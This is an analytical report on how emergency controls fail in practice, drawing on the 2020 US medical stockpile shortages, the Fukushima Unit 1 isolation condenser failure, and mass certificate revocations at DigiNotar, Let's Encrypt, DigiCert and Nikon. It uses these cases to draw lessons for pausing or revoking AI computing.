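
### The ventilator contract

The stockpile also held about 19,000 ventilators, which help patients breathe and need servicing once or twice a year. Vyaire Medical maintained some of them until its contract expired at the end of August 2019. The government awarded a broader contract to another company, Agiliti, and Vyaire protested, according to KTLA, a Los Angeles television station. Agiliti dates its maintenance contract to 24 January 2020, nearly five months after Vyaire's ended.

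On 1 April, The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that 2,109 ventilators were unavailable because of the lapse. That is about one in nine of the December stock. The number comes from a newspaper rather than an audit, but it fits the other evidence. President Trump said at the time that the government was holding back 10,000 ventilators, and congressional figures reported by Denver7 show that it had distributed 7,920 by early April. Adding the 2,109 gives a total of roughly 20,000.

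The dispute lengthened the interval between tests, which increased the expected unavailability, though no engineer had decided that a longer interval was safe. The government extended Agiliti's contract to speed up the work on the day the newspaper published its report.

California and New York also complained of receiving ventilators that did not work, according to a CNN report on the website of KVIA, a Texas station. The lapse may have led to these complaints, but so could transport damage or older faults.

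### What arrived, and how fast

Delivery was the stockpile's strongest point. In January and February 2020 staff mostly answered individual requests. Early in March the requests became too numerous, so officials adapted a plan for pandemic influenza that divided the stock among all jurisdictions by population. The influenza plan allowed 28 days for three rounds of shipments. Staff completed three rounds between 11 and 24 March and sent out 90% of the stock that was relevant to the pandemic. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists about:

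- 12 million N95s and 30 million other face masks
- 6 million face shields
- 5 million surgical gowns
- 16 million pairs of gloves

On 8 April, HHS confirmed that it was sending out all its remaining protective equipment (Biesecker 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*). The administration estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks. The N95s delivered from the stockpile amounted to about 0.3% of that number.

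Delivery probably went well because the staff had practice. They sent out drugs every year for small emergencies, including a botulism outbreak in Ohio in 2015, and they had learned from their mistakes in 2009. That year, a shipment reached Nebraska at 2:30 in the morning, four hours early, and contained only two cases of gloves. Texas received inaccurate packing lists, and Georgia wasn't warned in time to arrange guards. Some hospitals received unfamiliar models of N95 and had to repeat the fit test for each worker. Afterwards, the CDC delivered during working hours and told states more about what was coming.

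The problems of 2020 had more to do with who was in charge. HHS had moved the stockpile from the CDC to its preparedness office, ASPR, in October 2018. When the auditors asked for the integration plan, ASPR staff said they had never seen one. During the pandemic, stockpile workers had to stop to teach ASPR colleagues how they allocated supplies, and they had to switch between two agencies' computer systems. On 19 March, during the shipments, the White House made the Federal Emergency Management Agency the lead agency. States had received instructions for requesting supplies only two weeks earlier, and the established channels broke down.

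### Why there was so little to send

HHS committed $4.8 billion to stockpile purchases in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 relief. Nearly $3.5 billion of that was for anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million was for protective equipment.

There was a good argument for this. An anthrax vaccine expires after four years, and the US government is the main customer for such products, so a manufacturer might stop making them if the orders stopped. GAO found that four products from a single manufacturer cost $1.7 billion, more than a third of the total. Masks, by contrast, were cheap, and any distributor could supply them.

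The argument failed because it assumed that the market would still have masks in an emergency. Hospitals and manufacturers kept few in reserve, many states had cut their own stockpiles, and much of the supply came from abroad. The country's seemingly independent sources of masks all relied on the same factories. A second copy of a safety device likewise adds less protection than it seems to when the same fault can disable both copies.

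The government had tested for this weakness in August 2019 with an exercise called Crimson Contagion. The exercise realistically simulated an influenza pandemic and found that foreign governments would keep supplies for their own citizens, but it came far too late for anyone to fix the problem. ASPR circulated the findings in January 2020, the month the first American cases of COVID-19 appeared.

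The lapse in ventilator maintenance did less damage than the mask shortage and would have been much easier to prevent. The government was willing to pay for maintenance but had no working arrangement for the period between two contractors. A short extension of the old contract, or a second qualified firm, might have been enough. A slowdown feature that relies on one vendor to update its keys or firmware would have the same weakness.

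Planners had also sized the stock for an anthrax attack, which would probably hit one region, so officials could move supplies there from everywhere else, but a pandemic hits every region at once. In 2017, Patel and colleagues, who included Burel, cited an estimate that health workers would need between 1.7 and 3.5 billion N95s in a severe influenza pandemic. The 104 million in stock in 2006 would have covered only 3% to 6% of that. Restoring the old stock would have given hospitals some time, which matters a lot in the first weeks, but it would not have prevented the shortage.

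The influenza plan also assumed that doctors would identify patients by their symptoms, so the stockpile held no testing supplies. People without symptoms can spread COVID-19, which made tests essential.

An annual review should have caught such gaps, but HHS completed none for 2017, 2018 or 2019. The expert group behind the reviews was being reorganised, and ASPR officials told GAO that nobody had the job of finishing them. The missing reviews were probably not an important reason for the shortage, although the HHS Office of Inspector General treats them as one. Each review guided purchases about three years ahead, so the one for 2017 would have shaped spending in fiscal 2020. GAO also found that most recommendations were the same in 2015 and 2021, so three more reviews by the same experts would probably have recommended more anthrax vaccine. Rules for slowing AI could become outdated in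 a similar way if they were written around large training runs and the danger came from somewhere else.

### Ordering ventilators under the Defense Production Act

Once the warehouses were nearly empty, the government turned to a standby legal power, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows it to require companies to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. President Trump invoked it for ventilators on 27 March 2020, in an order concerning General Motors.

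HHS then announced seven more ventilator contracts, five of them under the Act. According to the American Hospital Association's *HHS to increase Strategic National Stockpile's ventilator count*, the companies promised 6,190 machines by 8 May, another 29,510 by 1 June and 137,431 in total by the end of the year. The first deadline fell a month after HHS confirmed it was shipping the last of its protective equipment.

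The government could therefore use its authority within days, but getting the ventilators took weeks or months. A priority order moves the government to the front of the queue, but the factory still has to find parts and build the machines. Two of the seven companies signed without compulsion, which suggests that unwillingness to sell was not the main obstacle. Still, by October 2020 the stockpile held 150,000 ventilators, about eight times as many as the previous December.

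### After the pandemic

Congress paid for most of the rebuilding with emergency money. HHS committed $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief funds to supplies for the stockpile in 2020 and 2021, mostly for ventilators and protective equipment. GAO published the stock levels alongside a target, set during the pandemic, of 90 days' supply:

| Item | December 2019 | October 2020 | February 2022 | 90-day target |
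|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 107 million | 626 million | 300 million |
| Surgical masks | 30.8 million | 157 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gowns or coveralls | 4.8 million | 1 million | 79 million | 265 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 2 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 150,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |

The stock of N95s did not return to its 2006 level until October 2020, when stocks of gloves and gowns were still lower than before the pandemic.

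The larger stock is also more expensive to keep. In 2022 officials were planning a five-year contract to store, repair and deploy all the ventilators, at about $111 million a year, or 13% of the stockpile's regular appropriation for 2022. Every machine would again depend on a single contract. Officials had no legal power to sell masks before they expired, so they could not recover part of the cost by rotating old stock into hospitals. Burel warned that public health money tends to shrink as memories of a crisis fade. A reserve bought with one-off funds is especially vulnerable to such cuts, as the masks of 2006 had already shown.

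Other reforms moved slowly. ASPR resumed the annual reviews and re-established the expert group in February 2022, but the first two new reviews did not meet most of the requirements Congress added in 2019. Officials drafted a modernisation strategy but put it on hold when the administration changed.

In May 2024, Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?* reported GAO's finding that HHS had still not fixed the problems states had when requesting and receiving supplies. GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Coordination Challenges* found that the main guidance document dated from 2014 and did not reflect the agency now in charge. HHS Office of Inspector General's *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security Over Stockpile Site A* found good security at one warehouse but some discrepancies in its inventory.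 The federal oversight website lists all six recommendations from the inspector general's 2023 report as open, including those on foreign suppliers and annual funding.

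## Emergency cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011

On 11 March 2011, Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had a full and working emergency cooling system, unlike the American stockpile, which ran out mostly because nobody had refilled it. The cooling system started automatically six minutes after that afternoon's earthquake, but within the hour a tsunami had made it useless. Until late that night, managers at the plant and in Tokyo still believed it was running.

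The three main official accounts agree on most of the timing but differ on some of the causes. A government committee reconstructed the first days almost minute by minute in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of its interim report. (TEPCO, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, owns the plant.) The National Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed its own commission, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compiled a detailed log, *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*.

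### Cooling without pumps

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers to remove this heat. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of cold water, condenses there and runs back down into the reactor. The water in the tank slowly boils away and leaves the building as steam through two vents in the wall. The system uses no pump, and the American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the condenser among the systems that need no alternating current (AC), the power supplied by the grid or a diesel generator.

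Each condenser had about 100 cubic metres of usable water, enough for roughly six hours without refilling. Two of its four valves were inside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor, and two were outside. Operators normally left three valves open and used the fourth, on the return pipe, to turn the condenser on and off.

Both condensers worked well at first. They started automatically at 14:52 and cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped them at 15:03 to keep the cooling rate within a limit of 55°C an hour. From 15:17 the operators switched one of them on and off three times to hold the pressure steady. Japanese safety analysts later simulated this period in *Analysis of isolation condenser behavior at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*. Their simulation assumed that the condenser performed as designed, and it reproduced the recorded pressure and water level well.

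The parliamentary commission did not settle whether the earthquake had caused a small coolant leak. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, the regulator Japan created after the accident, reviewed the question in 2014. The pressure record is strong evidence against a large break in the condenser's pipes, but not against a tiny leak.

The operators last closed the return valve at about 15:34. The power failed three minutes later, so the condenser happened to be off when they lost the ability to turn it on.

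### Why the valves closed

The condenser's pipes carry steam from the reactor out of the containment, so a broken pipe would release radioactive material. Sensors therefore compared the pressure on the two sides of a bend in the pipe. If the difference suggested a break, a detection circuit cut off its own current, which caused all the valves to close. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a fault in the circuit would also close the valves.

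When the tsunami flooded the battery system, the circuit lost its current. It responded as it would to a burst pipe and signaled the valves to close, just as the reactor was losing its other means of cooling. The nuclear engineer Tadashi Narabayashi, in *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, calls the design "a fail-dangerous system" in that situation. Closing the valves protects the public if a pipe breaks, but it cuts off cooling if the pipes are intact and the power is out.

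The investigators disagree about how far the inner valves closed. The valves needed 20 to 30 seconds to shut and ran on AC power, which failed at almost the same time. The IAEA treats them as having stayed open. The government committee thinks they stopped partway and let through too little steam to cool the reactor, and the Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the condenser's valves were almost completely closed. The committee has the better evidence. In October 2011 the tank of the condenser that operators had tried to restart was about 65% full, against a normal 80%. Nobody had refilled it, and a working condenser would have boiled away far more water.

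An expiring chip licence has a similar default, which is safe during an unauthorised training run but may do harm if the licence server has merely broken down.

### Eight generators and one flood

The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Units 1 to 4 had eight of them, including one that was out of service for inspection. The tsunami left all eight unusable. Only one generator in the whole plant, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, kept supplying power.

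Two of the eight generators were never under water. They stood in a separate building, but their switchboards were in its basement, which flooded. The parliamentary commission's summary omits this detail and describes the generators at Units 1, 2 and 4 as "totally destroyed". The spare generators had been placed apart from the others, but the equipment connecting them to the reactors was still exposed to the same flood. Adding spares does not protect against a shared fault like this one.

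Batteries made a large difference. Unit 1's battery switchboard flooded, but Unit 3's stayed dry, and operators there kept steam-driven cooling systems running until the early hours of 13 March.

Incompatible connectors hampered outside help. The parliamentary commission blames mismatched sockets for the failure of a backup line from a neighbouring power company, while the IAEA records damaged cables. Generator trucks from the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, arrived at about 21:30 with plugs that did not fit. TEPCO had asked whether helicopters could carry other trucks, but the trucks were too heavy. Workers then laid a 200-metre cable weighing more than a tonne and connected a generator truck at about 15:30 the next day. Six minutes later Unit 1's building exploded, probably because of hydrogen, and debris damaged the cable.

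The parliamentary commission found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the company and its regulators rather than the competence of any individual. In its account of Unit 1, the government committee gave more weight to training and equipment. Both explanations can be true, because a company that doesn't expect a flood has little reason to train for one.

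### Eight hours of error

When the power failed, the lights on the control panel went out. The operators could not remember whether they had left the return valve open or closed, and nobody thought of the fail-safe circuit.

Evidence soon built up that cooling had stopped. A water gauge started working again at 16:42 and showed the level falling. At 17:15 engineers in the plant's emergency centre calculated that the fuel would be exposed in about an hour, but neither they nor headquarters in Tokyo connected this with the condenser. At 17:50 operators went to check the tank and turned back when their radiation meter went off the scale.

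At 18:18 some of the panel lights came on again and showed that both outer valves were closed. The operators guessed correctly that the fail-safe had acted, and opened the valves. They saw a little steam above the building, then none. Fearing that the tank was short of water and that a pipe might burst, they closed the return valve again at 18:25. By then the fuel was probably uncovered. According to TEPCO's analysis, which the parliamentary commission cites, the fuel began to be exposed at about 18:10 and damaged at about 18:50.

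Staff at the emergency centre heard that the condenser had started, but did not understand that the operators had stopped it. The shift supervisor remembered reporting that there was little steam and that the condenser might not be working. The person who took the call thought that the tank merely needed more water. At 21:19 workers restored the water gauge with batteries from buses and contractors' offices, and it wrongly showed the fuel still covered. Masao Yoshida, the plant's superintendent, did not realise that the condenser had failed until about 23:50, more than eight hours after the power failed, when the pressure in the containment turned out to be above its permitted maximum.

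Nobody on the shift had operated the condenser before that day. Older colleagues had told some of them that a working condenser blew steam sideways out of the wall vents, nicknamed the "swine's snout", with a roar and a bluish flash. Looking for the steam would have been a good test of whether the condenser was working, but when they finally went out to look, they stood where they could not see the vents.

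The government committee concluded that staff had not received the training they needed to respond as conditions changed. It also asked TEPCO employees what such valves do when power is lost, and all said they thought the valves would close. They knew the principle but had never practised applying it. A test of the condenser that morning would almost certainly have succeeded without revealing this gap in training.

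The mistake mattered mainly because it delayed other ways of cooling the reactor. At 17:12 Yoshida had asked his staff to consider pumping in water with fire engines, which TEPCO had bought after a fire at another of its plants in 2007. None of the emergency centre's 12 teams thought this was its job, and nobody began until about 02:00. No TEPCO employee at the plant could operate the fire engines. Contractors agreed to do it, although their contract did not cover the work. They searched in the dark for the water inlet until they found someone who had helped install equipment there. The first water went in at about 04:00, and a steady supply began at 05:46.

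Better-informed managers would have started sooner, but they might not have saved the reactor. The reactor's pressure was about eight times what a fire engine could overcome, so they would first have had to open a relief valve. That required 120 volts from batteries the plant did not stock. They had only about three hours before fuel damage began. The committee declined to say whether earlier action would have prevented the damage, but thought it might have slowed it.

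### Venting the containment

By midnight the operators needed to release steam to keep the containment from breaking. Venting deliberately discharges radioactive gas, but the route they chose sent the gas first through a pool of water that captures over 99% of the iodine.

No one had vented a containment in Japan before, so TEPCO sought the government's consent as well as its own president's. Prime Minister Naoto Kan, Trade Minister Banri Kaieda and the nuclear regulator all agreed.

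| Time on 12 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:06 | Yoshida orders preparations for venting |
| About 01:30 | TEPCO's president approves, and TEPCO seeks the government's consent |
| 03:06 | TEPCO and the government announce the plan |
| 06:50 | Kaieda legally orders TEPCO to vent |
| 07:11 | Kan arrives by helicopter and urges Yoshida to hurry |
| 09:04 | Two operators enter the reactor building |
| 09:15 | They open the first valve by a quarter, as the procedure requires |
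| About 09:30 | A second pair turns back because of radiation |
| About 14:00 | Workers start a borrowed compressor to open a larger valve |
| About 14:30 | Pressure falls, which indicates that venting has begun |
| 15:36 | The building explodes |

Venting therefore began more than 14 hours after Yoshida's order and nearly eight hours after the minister's.

Most of that time went on physical work and on finding out how to do it. The manual's procedure was for operators to open the valves by pressing buttons in the control room. Without power, staff had to work out which valves they needed, where they were and whether anyone could turn them by hand. They fetched drawings from an office building that was closed because of earthquake damage. Yoshida had already banned entry to the reactor building because of the radiation, and the operators chose senior colleagues over younger ones for the job.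 After the second pair failed, staff needed a portable compressor, which the plant did not have. They found one in a contractor's office at about 12:30, and an employee there altered a fitting to connect it.

The government committee and the IAEA differ on what happened to the second pair. The committee says they gave up on the way to the room with the valve. The IAEA says they entered it and that one of them received 106 millisieverts of radiation, above the emergency limit of 100. The two bodies also cite different laws as the basis for Kaieda's order.

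Some officials in Tokyo suspected plant staff of hesitating. The government committee found no evidence of that, and blamed the mistaken belief about the condenser and the lack of preparation for a total loss of power. Seeking permission probably caused little delay. Headquarters asked staff to wait for the 03:00 announcement, but at that time they were still working out how to open the valves. Staff also agreed to wait until the nearby town of Okuma had evacuated. They received confirmation at 09:02, two minutes after the planned start, although some residents had not left.

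Kaieda's order legally required TEPCO to do what it was already trying to do, but the order could not supply a compressor or lower the radiation. An order to pause an AI training run would be similarly delayed if the data centre's engineers had never worked out how to do it.

### Changes to testing and backup equipment

Before the accident, the plant's emergency manual covered faults that began inside the plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. It did not address the loss of both AC power and batteries, and it relied on working instruments. Japan's new rules are broader and require operators to evaluate their measures against severe accidents, with seven groups of accident sequences for reactors of Fukushima's general type. The Nuclear Regulation Authority also requires filtered vents, which remove much of the radioactive material from the gas, though they cannot filter gas that leaks through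 a damaged containment.

TEPCO (2022) attributes the accident to the widespread loss of safety functions and the lack of advance preparation, and says it has based safety measures at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on those findings.

These changes address equipment and design more directly than the operators' confusion. The regulator's published analysis of a complete loss of AC power, for example, assumes that a steam-driven cooling system starts. Such systems at Fukushima needed battery power to start, so the analysis covers a milder case than the one Unit 1 faced. A computer model cannot show whether a shift can find the right valve by torchlight or whether a manager will understand a hurried telephone call. Operators would have to practise these tasks with the power and instruments switched off.

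## Digital certificates and the difficulty of revoking them at once

The padlock in a web browser depends on a digital certificate, a signed file that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. If a thief copies the key, or if the certificate should never have been issued, the company that issued it can revoke it, withdrawing trust before the certificate expires. Unlike the operators at Fukushima, who had never used their condenser before the accident, certificate issuers revoke certificates every day, but they run into difficulties when they have to revoke a great many at once.

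Revocation matters for AI because the provenance tools already on sale use it. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a part of the company's attestation software that checks whether a chip's identity certificate has been revoked. A chip with a revoked certificate would still run, but it could no longer prove its identity to anyone who checked the certificate's status.

### How browsers check certificates

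Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates. Before signing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name, for instance by asking the applicant to add a random value to the domain's public records. Browsers accept signatures only from authorities on a built-in list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the main lists, and few customers would buy certificates from an authority they had removed. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of authorities and browser makers, writes the common rules, including the deadlines for revocation.

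Browsers have two older ways to check whether a certificate is still valid. They can download a list of revoked certificates from the certificate authority, but these lists can be long and go out of date between downloads. Or they can query the authority's server about a single certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). This is quicker, but it delays the page and reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting.

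Both methods need a reply from a server. When none came, most browsers treated the certificate as valid, a policy called soft-fail. This works when the failure is accidental but poorly when an attacker causes it. Somebody who uses a stolen certificate to impersonate a bank must already control part of the connection between the customer and the bank, and can usually block the revocation check as well. The browser then gets no reply and opens the false site.

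The opposite policy, hard-fail, would block every site whose certificate status the browser could not confirm. A broken server at one large certificate authority could then make millions of legitimate websites unreachable. The designers of the Fukushima condenser faced a similar choice when they decided what its valves should do if they lost power.

Browser makers have since found a better method, collecting the revocation data in advance. In 2022 Mozilla began requiring authorities to register the addresses of their complete revocation lists, so that Firefox could load the data beforehand instead of relying on a request to an authority's server at the moment of connection, which an attacker could block (Mozilla, 2022).

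### DigiNotar, 2011

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one valid for any Google address. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it did not tell the browser makers or the public. It missed the Google certificate, which somebody used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, until an Iranian Gmail user reported a strange warning in late August. Chrome had shown the warning because Google had built a record of its own genuine keys into the browser.

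DigiNotar could not revoke all the fraudulent certificates individually because its records did not list them all. Browser makers instead removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, so their browsers rejected all its certificates, including the legitimate ones. Many Dutch government services relied on these certificates, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a week at the government's request. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

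Mozilla reasonably cites DigiNotar as evidence that browsers need to support revocation. The case is at least as good an argument for a second, blunter control held by a different organisation, because DigiNotar, which had the authority and the capability to revoke certificates, was the organisation the intruder had compromised.

### Let's Encrypt, 2020

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically, had a much less dangerous problem. A domain's owner can publish a record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it, and an authority must check this record shortly before signing. On 29 February 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that its software had sometimes skipped this check for certificates covering several domains. The error affected about 3 million certificates, or 2.6% of its certificates then in use.

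Real harm was unlikely, because a domain owner would have had to forbid Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates after somebody had already obtained one, and somebody would then have had to request another within about a month. *Let's Encrypt*, the incident report by the organisation's director Josh Aas (username jaas), began as a request for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exceptions to the deadlines. A certificate authority must decide for itself whether prompt revocation would do more harm than good, and defend its decision in public.

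Let's Encrypt had until 03:00 UTC on 5 March, about five days after the discovery, to revoke the affected certificates. By then it had revoked 1,711,396 of them, or 56%, but nearly all of these were certificates that websites had already replaced or were not using. It had treated only 445 as urgent, because the domain's record forbade Let's Encrypt to issue them. It left the other 1,336,893 in place, and internet scans showed that about 65% of those were still in use.

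Let's Encrypt's main reason was that Firefox users who suddenly saw many error messages on those sites would look for a way around them, and the top Google result for the message explained how to turn off the revocation check. Few would turn it back on, and others would learn to ignore security warnings in general. A mass revocation over a technicality could therefore have made revocation less effective in the next real attack. This is a good argument, although it would apply to almost any large revocation, as Let's Encrypt admitted.

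The remaining certificates would soon expire, because Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted only 90 days. Its staff also checked twice a week for any that websites had replaced and revoked those. About half of the remaining certificates were still valid on 27 March, and the last one stopped being valid on 29 May, twelve weeks after the deadline.

The organisation concluded that it could not expect small websites to have someone on call at night. It proposed a protocol, which became ACME Renewal Information (ARI), through which an authority could tell a website's software to replace a certificate early, without waiting for a person to read an email. In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (Ladd, 2024), a discussion on Mozilla's security mailing list, the engineer Matt Palmer described ARI as the right way to respond to a failed revocation. He contrasted it with the response of Entrust,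 another authority, which had been late to revoke certificates several times and, as he recalled, had mostly promised to try harder.

### DigiCert, July 2024

DigiCert, one of the largest commercial authorities, had to act much faster. Until 2018, the CA/Browser Forum's rules gave authorities 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of 15 listed problems. *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) extended the deadline to five days for the less urgent ones. Authorities must still revoke within 24 hours if there is evidence that they did not properly check who controls a domain.

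For one of its checks, DigiCert asked applicants to publish a random value in their domain's records. In some cases the value needed an underscore in front so that it could not match somebody else's ordinary web address. DigiCert's systems had left the underscore out since about 2019. The flaw affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. DigiCert had about 20 million valid certificates at the time, according to heise online's *DigiCert*, so roughly one in 240 was affected.

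The company's own account, Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, gives this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the flaw on Mozilla's incident tracker |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It identifies the certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer is seeking a court order |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids it to revoke that customer's certificates |
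| 30 July, 19:52 | It decides to delay revocation, until 3 August at the latest |
| 1 August | It stops sorting customers' requests and extends the deadline for everyone |
| 3 August, 19:30 | It revokes the website certificates |

DigiCert spent the first 20 hours compiling the list and writing to customers. The team that could search the certificate database was not readily available when the problem came to light. DigiCert started the 24-hour clock only when it had the list, and other participants in the discussion asked whether the rules allowed that.

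Many customers missed DigiCert's warning. Some took the email for a phishing attempt, and others said it never arrived. DigiCert also put a banner on its management website, but some customers did not log in during those five days. Most customers replaced certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems could not finish in a day.

At first DigiCert refused every request for more time. It relented after hearing from operators of critical infrastructure, who could not replace their certificates without interrupting important services. DigiCert (2024) then invited customers in "exceptional circumstances" to apply by email, with an explanation and a completion date. Many applied, and staff could not quickly tell which customers ran critical services and which were just disorganised. Checking the claims also took time away from replacing certificates, so DigiCert gave everyone the extension.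 DigiCert's later report is a better source on this than heise online, which reported that only customers who applied in writing benefited.

It is not clear that anyone had the authority to grant this extension. DigiCert said in its notice that talks with browser makers had put it in a position to delay. In the discussion under Rowley's report, Google's Chrome team said it had told DigiCert that Chrome could not grant exceptions, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that this delay alone would not lead to sanctions. The team later agreed that the threat to critical infrastructure had been real. In practice, the certificate authority decides whether to delay, and browser makers judge that decision later. DigiCert had reason to take that judgement seriously, because Chrome had announced about a month earlier that it would remove Entrust, partly over late revocations.

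Anyone writing an emergency rule with exceptions needs to decide in advance who qualifies. DigiCert had no list of critical systems when it started revoking certificates, and a day was not enough time to make one. A government that ordered a pause in AI computing would have the same problem if hospitals and laboratories shared the machines and nobody had recorded who was using which machines.

### The restraining order

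Alegeus Technologies, a customer that runs payment systems for American health benefits, sued DigiCert for breach of contract in a federal court in Utah on 30 July. It asked for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can issue before hearing the other side. The court granted the order that afternoon, for up to seven days.

According to the filings quoted in *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Alegeus had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of CA/Browser Forum slides by Brian Holland, lists Alegeus's other arguments: patients would lose access to their health accounts, Alegeus would face penalties and lawsuits, and a week's delay would not harm DigiCert, whose mistake had caused the problem.

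That last point left out website users, whom revocation protects and whom nobody represented in court. Holland noted that the judge had not received all the contract documents. DigiCert maintained that its terms of use, which the main contract incorporated by reference, allowed it to revoke certificates without notice whenever industry rules required it.

The order covered 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand of those affected. The two sides settled within days, and DigiCert revoked all the certificates together on 3 August. Palmer later conceded that there is no public evidence that the order by itself delayed anything. But it arrived 51 minutes before DigiCert decided on the general delay, so it may well have contributed.

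A commenter on the blog post, Alex, pointed out that Alegeus had plainly authorised its own certificates, since it was suing to keep them. The risk in waiting a week was therefore tiny, while patients would have borne the consequences of revoking them. Palmer answered arguments of this kind by saying that a certificate issued outside the rules has lost its guarantee, and whoever wants to keep it must show that it is safe. He compared revocation to taking away a reckless driver's licence before there is a crash. Alex's argument is stronger for these 72 certificates, but Palmer's rule is easier to defend for 83,267, because nobody could have investigated them all in a day.

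In June 2025, *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation* (Palmer, 2025) suggested two ways to stop other customers from using the courts to delay revocation. Browser makers could shorten the deadline so that customers had no time to reach a judge, or they could automatically expel any certificate authority that revoked late, even under a court order. Roman Fischer objected that the second would push people to break the law to save their business. Suchan Seo doubted that the first would work, because authorities must keep publishing fresh revocation data and a court could forbid them to list a particular certificate.

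The first proposal's deeper problem is that it would make revocation more usable by making it impossible to review in time, and a control is hard to call legitimate if nobody can challenge it before the damage is done. In the same discussion, Antonios Chariton made the more modest suggestion that certificate authorities should study the law where they operate, write the right to revoke clearly into their contracts, and be ready to explain to a judge what harm delay would cause. A court could still issue another order, but the judge would at least hear both sides.

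### Nikon's camera certificates, 2025

Nikon's case is smaller but directly involves a provenance tool. On 27 August 2025 the company released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard for content credentials. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organisations and others who need to show that their pictures are genuine.

Nikon's C2PA service for the Z6 III lasted about a week. Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two of the cameras, got round it using the multiple-exposure mode, which combines a stored picture with a new one. He took a picture with a camera that had no certificate and loaded the file into the one that did, which blended the two pictures and signed the result as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and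 suspended the service the next day.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates but left the old ones in the cameras. A camera deleted its certificate only when the owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so anyone who wanted to forge pictures could keep the certificate by not connecting. Horshack then wrote software that disguised any digital image as a Nikon raw file, and got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

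Later in September, Nikon revoked all the certificates. It told customers in an email, reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, that the credentials on images they had already signed were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers therefore lost their proof as well as forgers. Nikon could hardly have avoided this, because the flaw had existed since launch and no signature was old enough to be safe.

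Even then the forged pictures passed inspection. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed it, as they should have. The code of *c2pa-crypto 0.8.2*, a library for checking content credentials, shows how this could happen. Its function for requesting a certificate's revocation status returned an ordinary result instead of an error if it received no response, and the version built for web browsers did not send a request at all. This is soft-fail again, more than a decade after DigiNotar. In a later version, *c2pa 0.85.2*, a setting determines whether the software may fetch the revocation status.

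Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the maintainers of one popular tool to turn the check on by default. Nikon had the authority to revoke and did so within weeks, but making the revocation effective depended partly on software that other people wrote and ran. A chip maker would face the same problem if it revoked a chip's certificate and its customers' checking software ignored the change. Nikon also had no replacement for the old service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted in August that the authenticity service was still off.

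### Plans that authorities must test

After the DigiCert incident, the industry made certificate authorities prepare for mass revocation. Mozilla required a finished plan by 1 September 2025. The CA/Browser Forum then adopted a similar rule for all publicly trusted website certificates in *Ballot SC-089* (2025), with 29 authorities in favour, none against and Entrust abstaining. Since 1 December 2025, authorities have had to state publicly that they keep such a plan, test it every year and learn from the results.

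Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* says a mass revocation plan needs a trigger, named people, up-to-date contact details, targets for each phase and a list of the tasks that still need a human. The sample plan treats revoking as few as 100 certificates as a possible mass event. An outside assessor must review the plan and evidence from tests of it. These tests may be simulations or tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary crisis.

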